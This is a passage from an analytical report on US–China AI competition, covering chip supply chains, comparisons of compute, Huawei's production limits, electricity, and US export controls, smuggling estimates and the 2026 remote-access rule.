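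On balance, the evidence up to mid-2026 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan about the Chinese government, since there is no good public evidence of a state effort to reach superintelligence first. Their case is weaker for the leading Chinese companies, several of which say they want AGI and are building the same kinds of systems as their American rivals.

If the Chinese government is not trying to be first, the United States should find it easier to stay ahead. But the argument against slowing down becomes weaker, because it assumes that China would press on to superintelligence even if the United States slowed down. Chinese leaders could still change their minds. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, warn that talk of a race may create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. They also argue that AI has no finish line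 and that a country can't win such a contest in any lasting way without conquering or permanently disabling its rival, though they accept that AI able to improve itself might be an exception.

### Questions that need more than two actors

Considering only the US and China is enough to forecast which country will have the most capable model in the next year or two. No other country is close, and the Chinese companies' reasons for building their models make little difference to that forecast. A forecast for the early 2030s should also include Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, since the American chip lead depends on all of them. Predicting whether a developer will delay a model for safety requires looking at individual companies, especially the gaps between the American ones.

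The two-country model only partly fits an agreement to limit AI. A deal between the American and Chinese governments could currently cover almost every frontier developer, and after the two presidents met in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced an official dialogue on AI. But the AI Futures Project, which published "Why America Wins", now wants more countries involved. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its July 2026 proposal calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China within a deal among all the major powers.

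That plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", long enough for other countries to build large data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that better algorithms will eventually let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A two-country agreement could therefore work for a few years and then fail because of a country that never signed it.

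Misuse already involves more than two actors. Chan warned the committee that someone planning an attack could divide the work between American and Chinese models so that no one company saw enough to stop it. A larger American lead would not prevent this, but the two governments could make it harder by sharing information about suspicious users.

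## The US lead in AI chips and China's own production

Chinese companies can no longer count on the allied manufacturers that make American-designed AI chips, so China is trying to do nearly every step in the supply chain itself. It is close behind on some steps and many years behind on others.

### From design to data centre

The first stage in making an AI chip is design, in which engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google lay out the chip's circuits with specialised software. Much of that software comes from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of this stage at 85% and the Chinese share at 5%. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, and Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips.

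Lithography machines then print the circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which print coarser lines because their light has a longer wavelength. SMIC can print finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

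TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo. The process it uses for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, according to Epoch AI's report on Huawei's roadmap.

Nvidia buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its processors from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. China's own suppliers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are only beginning to produce HBM in volume, and their products are two generations behind.

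In packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC dominates this step too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks TSMC's packaging as one of three critical inputs, along with TSMC's wafers and HBM. China is better placed in packaging than in lithography or memory, because foreign chip companies have outsourced simpler packaging to Chinese firms for decades.

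Finally, someone has to put the chips in a building with power and cooling. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, and they count more than 24 in China. Both figures include data centres that do no AI work. (JPMorganChase's figure for China was 31.9 gigawatts, and published estimates differ by as much as a factor of 15.)

China has some leverage over this chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. But China depends more on other countries than the United States does. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the US economy to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors of all kinds.

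### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead range from about 2:1 to about 25:1, mostly because they measure different things. The last row of this table comes from Everlyn and colleagues, and the other rows use Epoch AI's figures.

| What is compared | Date | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced: Nvidia and Huawei | 2026 | about 25 to 1 |
| Compute owned: five American companies and all Chinese companies | end of 2025 | about 14 to 1 |
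| Compute at one site: Colossus 2 and Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | about 14 to 1 |
| Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | October 2026 | about 7 to 1 |
| Peak speed per chip: Nvidia B300 and Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | about 7 to 1 |
| Number of chips produced: Nvidia and Huawei | 2026 | about 4 to 1 |
| Power capacity of all data centres | end of 2026 | about 2.3 to 1 |

Speed per chip is the easiest of these to check, because Nvidia and Huawei both publish specifications. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision format called FP4, and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. At a slightly higher precision, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips about four years behind.

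The gap is narrower for work that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. The better-equipped version of the Ascend 950 has half the memory bandwidth of the B300. Assuming the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, Epoch calculates that buyers get 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia but the same bandwidth. Nvidia's better software probably shifts both comparisons in its favor in practice.

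DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, published benchmark results in which its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics. This is weak evidence that China has caught up, because the H200 is older than the B300 and the company reported the results itself.

#### Production

Epoch's ratio of 25 to 1 reflects both the speed of the chips and the number produced. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 per chip, and Nvidia's to 23 million, or nearly 4 per chip. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and only 6% as much even at the favourable end of Epoch's range.

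The estimate of Huawei's volume is the less certain part. Epoch derived it from the memory Huawei could plausibly obtain from each source, some of it smuggled. The total matches what the company itself expected, according to the Wall Street Journal.

This comparison covers only two companies, so it leaves out other suppliers in both countries. Google's chips are a large part of American supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's processors reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch assumes, including its Chinese competitors would raise the Chinese total only to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the year.

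Nvidia sells worldwide, and some of its chips reach China. The 25-to-1 ratio therefore overstates the American lead in compute available today, though it is a good measure of how far China is from replacing foreign chips.

#### Installed compute

The 14-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute comes from Epoch AI's count of chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimated that these make up roughly a third of China's total. Adding them would raise China's share of installed compute from just over 5% to around 8% and lower the ratio to about 9 to 1.

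Epoch's October 2026 estimate instead follows the chips through customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Taiwan's export figures cover a large share of the world's supply. Epoch then adds the chips China makes for itself, which gives the ratio of about 7 to 1. A chip that Microsoft owns but keeps in Europe counts as American in the ownership data but as European in the customs-based estimate.

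*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs estimate, puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. The share for the whole period since 2022 was 72%, so the lead was still growing. The report also says that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, which means that the average chip elsewhere was about twice as powerful as the average chip in China.

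ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a slightly higher estimate, that China has access to about an eighth of world compute. All these estimates could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese compute cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds, because China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

#### A single site

Satellite images offer a partial check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses high-resolution images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia to count the cooling units on and around each building. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can use. Cottier and Bye left out buildings in the northern part of the campus, which had few cooling towers or none. Four other buildings had enough cooling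 for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Coloured blurs on some images showed that cooling fans were turning, and vapour hung over one of the towers. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. They inferred from Huawei's sales over time that these held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth the size of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed others, but building one the size of Colossus 2 from these chips would take more than all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

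#### What each developer can use

National totals also don't show how much compute the leading American developers have. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, more than all Chinese companies owned combined, even counting smuggled chips.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and the other major companies focused purely on AI rent most of the compute they use. The only exception was xAI, before SpaceX acquired it. Renting lets these companies grow as fast as the big cloud companies buy chips. Chinese developers have less money to rent or buy chips. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the gap between American and Chinese developers would therefore remain even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

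### What limits Chinese production

Memory is the more urgent of Huawei's two problems. Before American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei is making this year, about 430,000 use the rest of that stockpile or HBM smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

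The remaining 750,000 don't use HBM. Running a language model has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. Then it writes the answer a little at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again at each step. Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 with cheaper, slower memory for the first stage and saves its HBM for chips that do the second.

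CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch's model uses an industry estimate that the company will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch finds, Nvidia would out-produce Huawei by nearly 200 to 1 in 2026 and about 100 to 1 in 2028. The reasons change between those dates:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte.
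- In 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much usable HBM but gets about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte.

So as China solves its memory problem, the weakness of its processors takes over as the main limit.

The 2028 figure, which puts Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output, is somewhat low as a baseline because it leaves out chips that don't need HBM. If all the memory in those chips is Chinese, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory is already about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips without HBM, but the company could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

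#### Making processors without EUV

Huawei's other problem is that SMIC cannot print circuits as densely as TSMC can. Epoch expects China to make its own EUV machines only after 2030. It thinks SMIC will stay at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until then, while TSMC moves to 1.6- and 1.4-nanometre processes by 2029. TSMC's best process would remain about twice as dense as SMIC's. The nanometre figures are generation labels and no longer measure anything on the chip.

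Huawei can compensate with bigger chips, but these are harder to make. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working chips, or yield, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. SMIC does not publish yields for its advanced processes, so Epoch illustrates the problem with an assumed one. If 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each, then at the same defect rate only 12% of chips the size of a large AI processor, 800 square millimetres, would work.

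The formula helps to explain why Huawei's Ascend 950 uses smaller pieces of silicon than its previous AI chip. The earlier chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends more on SMIC, uses two of about 400 square millimetres. At Epoch's assumed defect rate, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. Real yields may be higher, since chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

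#### The roadmap to 2031

In September 2025, Huawei's chairman at the time, Eric Xu, promised to release a new chip every year, each with double the compute of the last (InnovationAus, *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*). A year later, the company raised its target to a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from the fourfold gain implied by the earlier plan, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

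A sevenfold gain over the Ascend 950 would give 14 quadrillion operations a second, slightly more than the B300 already performs. The earlier plan scheduled that generation for late 2028, when Nvidia expects to be shipping Feynman, the successor to Rubin. Some of the gain comes from redesigning the chip for low-precision arithmetic, which helps only with models that can use it. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030.

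Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack layers of circuits. Two layers of SMIC's transistors take up no more area on the package than one, and signals can take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with this design, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

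Stacking is harder for AI chips than for phone chips. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Stacking also lowers the yield, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate Epoch assumes, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of full-sized AI chips would, before counting any mistakes in joining the layers. Huawei could raise the yield by using smaller pieces or reducing defects before the first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack the much denser circuits of its Feynman chips in 2028.

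### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so fast links between them can partly offset their slower individual speeds. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192.

A full SuperPoD would have about 17 times the peak arithmetic of an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s. But in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are sending at once. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the whole system, and messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. The system's performance depends on software that keeps most traffic local, and Huawei has not published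 the measurements that would show how well the system works.

Data in Nvidia's system slows to about a ninth of its speed when it leaves the rack, so large training runs on Nvidia chips also have to keep traffic local. Some models suit Huawei's design, especially those that send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, spread over many chips. Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in large systems.

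Attempts to train large models on Chinese chips have had mixed results. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to Huawei's software, and its *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips in general as buggy and poorly documented. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already train a very large model, though probably at a higher cost.

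*Supernodes hold promise to break China's AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026) lists cost, power and scale as the remaining problems with such systems. Supernodes also don't increase China's total number of chips. A SuperPoD can help one developer use 8,192 chips well, but other developers then can't use those chips, and Huawei is making only about 320,000 of the Ascend 950s with fast memory this year.

### Electricity

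China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Data centres also use a smaller share of its electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that they used 140 terawatt-hours in China in 2024 and 184–231 in the United States. Those amounts equal a little over 1% of 2025 generation in China and 4 to 5% in the United States.

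American developers have trouble getting power quickly. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States imports many of its transformers, some from China. OpenAI warns that an "electron gap" threatens the American lead, though it is asking the government to make it easier to build power plants for companies like itself. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months.

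But China doesn't have enough chips to use its advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the compute that Huawei produces in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Even matching Nvidia's entire 2026 output with such chips would take about 48 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of what China plans to add in an average year. (The true share would be higher, because cooling takes extra power and two thirds of the planned growth is in renewables, which do not run all the time.)

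Cheap power lets China run older, less efficient chips and large, power-hungry systems that would be hard to power in the United States, but it doesn't increase China's supply of chips. Everlyn and colleagues describe a shortage of AI capacity in China even though data centres have high vacancy rates and developers are competing on price. Many of the empty buildings predate the AI boom and don't suit AI chips, but export restrictions also limit the supply of chips for new ones.

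The United States could instead have more chips than it can power. If American companies could run only half the compute they would otherwise have, the American advantage would halve, shortening the lead by seven to nine months under the earlier conversion from ratios to time. That would matter in a close contest, but it is much less than the lead of two years or more that the present ratios imply. Newer chips also produce more computing from the same power. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

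Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of electricity. To do that, China would first need many more chips.

### When China could catch up

China could stop depending on foreign chips well before it matches American compute. It would only need its own factories to meet its needs, even if the chips were slow and its companies had to manage with fewer of them. About two thirds of Huawei's chips in 2026 already use memory that could come from Chinese suppliers. Matching the United States is much harder because American supply is growing so fast. By Epoch's estimates, Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 100 million in 2028, or 2.1-fold a year. If Nvidia kept up that pace, Huawei's output would have to grow about 4.7-fold every year to match it in 2030.

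Epoch's optimistic scenario falls well short of this. It assumes that China's production of wafers for HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and that Huawei's output reaches 12–18 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia produced no more in 2030 than in 2028, it would still produce about seven times as much as Huawei. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, it would be 24 to 36 times Huawei's, a ratio about the same as today's or higher.

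The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, claiming that the company would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's main estimate, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as Nvidia will make in 2028. The claim fits better if the starting point is what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone, where the gap is 200 to 1. In either case, Huawei will not increase production a hundredfold by 2027.

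Forecasters disagree more about the 2030s. In the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter defends the *AI 2027* forecast of a large American lead in 2027 but gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it might master EUV by then. Scott Alexander thought China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s. Epoch also allows that Huawei may eventually catch up if stacking works, its software matures and it gets access to a better manufacturing process.

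Even with a working EUV machine, SMIC would have to install many more, learn to use them at good yields and find enough memory for the extra processors. China would then need some years of high output to match the chips that American companies had already installed. This would take too long if the decisive period came in 2027 or 2028. China could catch up by then only if it got far more foreign chips or American companies lost their supply from Taiwan. For 2033 or later, the American lead depends on how soon China can build EUV machines and stack large chips, and nobody has yet done either outside the present supply chain.

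## Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

Huawei can't close the production gap by 2028, but Chinese developers also use American-designed chips, which they buy under licence, get from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. All three routes depend on American rules and how well the government enforces them. A decision in Washington could therefore shrink the chip lead even if Chinese chipmaking doesn't improve.

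### How the rules have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls. At first it restricted sales to particular companies, including Huawei in 2019. It turned to whole classes of AI chips in 2022, and since then American policy has both tightened and loosened:

- October 2022: BIS requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and presumes that it will refuse.
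- October 2023: BIS broadens the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment to close loopholes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the changes.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide limits that the Trump administration dropped in May.
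- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. It lifts the restriction in July, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.
- September 2025: BIS extends its restrictions on listed companies to firms that those companies own. In November it suspends the change for a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
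- January 2026: BIS stops presuming that it will refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips.
- November 2026: BIS restricts the sale of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Washington dropped or suspended each of the three restrictions listed for 2025 within about four months of issuing it. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, which hold back Chinese production, have lasted longer, but the rules on which finished chips Chinese developers can buy keep changing.

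Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge each application to sell H200 chips in China on its merits. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China still face a presumption of refusal.

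Officials have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if these were all H200s, the licences would cover about as much compute as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. But the approved chips may not all reach China. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI was unsure in April 2026 how many more chips would legally reach China under the looser rules.

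### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

Epoch combined two estimates to get this figure. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch discounts that total because some allegations may be false or overstated, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid that market. Its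 median is 700,000.

The detection rate matters a lot, but there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch was guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other researchers have published similar totals, but their work is not independent of Epoch's. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from a 2024 figure by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch drew on the same work for its black-market calculation.

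Trade statistics are a better check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is a large amount to pass through one country, though some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

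#### The Megaspeed allegations

In the largest case on Epoch AI's list, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The second largest concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centres and was a major Nvidia customer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving the company.

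News reports cited by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own count found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The important number for chip supply is the missing 50,000, which would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown in court that these processors reached China, so Epoch allows for the possibility that none did.

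Gooding reports in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* that on 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against three people for allegedly conspiring to divert American technology to China on behalf of Megaspeed and others. These charges are also unproven. Nvidia's chief executive has told Congress that the company broke no trade laws.

Even if all the missing chips went to China, they would account for only about 6% of the compute, including smuggled chips, that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Epoch had already included Megaspeed in its estimate months before the November announcement, so confirmation of the investigation does not justify adding another 111,000 chips. The case matters more as evidence about enforcement, because Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed after Commerce began its inquiry.

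### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were barred from importing. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). No hardware crosses a border, and the customer only sends instructions and receives results.

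The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have had reasons to let Chinese companies keep renting chips. Renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept them as customers of American cloud providers, and left the United States with access it could later threaten to cut off. Pressure to change the policy grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips overseas.

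Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to research from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in *The China syndrome*. ChinaTalk puts China's total, including rented and smuggled chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A quarter of that is about 700,000, so Chinese developers may get about as much compute from legal rentals as from smuggled chips.

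These estimates and the earlier formula for turning ratios into time give a rough idea of how much the leaks have helped. The table uses the world's compute at the end of 2025 and growth of 2.5 times a year.

| Chips counted as Chinese | American advantage | Time for China to reach the present American level |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, without smuggled ones | about 14 to 1 | 2.9 years |
| Smuggled chips added | about 9 to 1 | 2.4 years |
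| Rented chips added too | about 6.5 to 1 | 2.0 years |

Smuggling and renting have together more than halved the American advantage but shortened the lag by only about ten months. The lag is also about two years if smuggling is at the top of Epoch's range and rentals are left out. The American lead in compute therefore remains despite considerable evasion, though ten months is longer than many estimates of the lead in models.

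### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

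A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same rule applies if the data centre serves foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents, or companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for other customers and then switch them to Chinese customers without a licence.

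"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Frontier training runs use far more, and BIS adds up the chips across linked data centres that work as one, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training project.

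Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule.

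The rule has several gaps. It regulates the supply of chips but not their rental, so a data centre that already has all the chips it wants mainly risks losing access to future ones. It also depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

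Data centres inside the United States are another exception. The Carnegie Endowment points out that selling chips to a company in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to restrict who uses the chips from abroad. According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States.

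If the government enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers could lose much of the quarter of their compute that they rent. But it can also approve applications, as it did with the H200.

### Do the controls keep China behind?

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers remain behind because they lack compute, not talent. It thinks tighter chip controls, combined with curbs on distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. The AI Futures Project also expects the length of the American lead to depend on how strongly the controls are enforced. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. The AI Futures Project sells neither chips nor models, but it has a published forecast to defend.

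Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese developers say scarce compute is a main constraint, blame export controls for the shortage and worry about falling further behind. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

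Anthropic chose these statements to support its case, and executives may find it convenient to blame Washington for weak results. The statements are still fairly credible, because a company hoping to buy more chips has a reason to play down how much they would help. Saying they would help a lot gives American officials grounds to refuse the sale.

They do not show how much of the gap the controls cause, because Chinese companies also have less money. The AI Futures Project's figures from April 2025 can be used to roughly separate the two causes. In those figures, Chinese companies pay 60% more for compute and spend a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips. Together, these differences imply an American advantage in compute of 6.4 to 1, close to the last row of the table. By the same formula, lower spending accounts for about 18 months of the two-year lag and the higher price for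 the other six.

Six months is probably too low, because the controls cause some of the difference in spending. A company can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell it, and investors may put less money into a developer that can't get them. But the calculation suggests that lifting the controls would not bring Chinese developers level with American ones.

#### The case against the controls

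Nvidia and some China analysts, including Paul Triolo, think the controls defeat their own purpose. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and their orders pay for Huawei to improve. American firms meanwhile lose sales that would have paid for research. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction, by Epoch AI's count. The American government now has one too, because it negotiated a 25% share of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

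There is some evidence that the controls have encouraged Chinese substitutes. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a September report that reached this conclusion. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that also supports it.

Anthropic replies that China began its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls, and that these programmes have not produced a serious rival to American and allied chips. The first point is only a partial answer, since a government that already wants self-sufficiency can still try harder once it loses access to imports. The second is stronger, because Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in compute. Any boost the controls give to Chinese chipmaking has so far replaced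 only a small part of the compute they take away.

China's treatment of the H20 also counts against the argument from Nvidia's side that access to American chips keeps China dependent on them. The Chinese government restricted imports soon after Washington allowed the sales, which should have been difficult if China were dependent. Selling chips may still take some customers from Huawei, but the Chinese government can limit that whenever it likes.

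The objection is also weaker against controls on equipment than against controls on chips, because a ban on EUV machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply the customers it gains from a ban on Nvidia's chips. The United States can sell some chips and keep the equipment rules, which is roughly what it has done since January 2026. The drawback is that Chinese developers get more compute now than their own suppliers could have provided.

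#### Openness and efficiency

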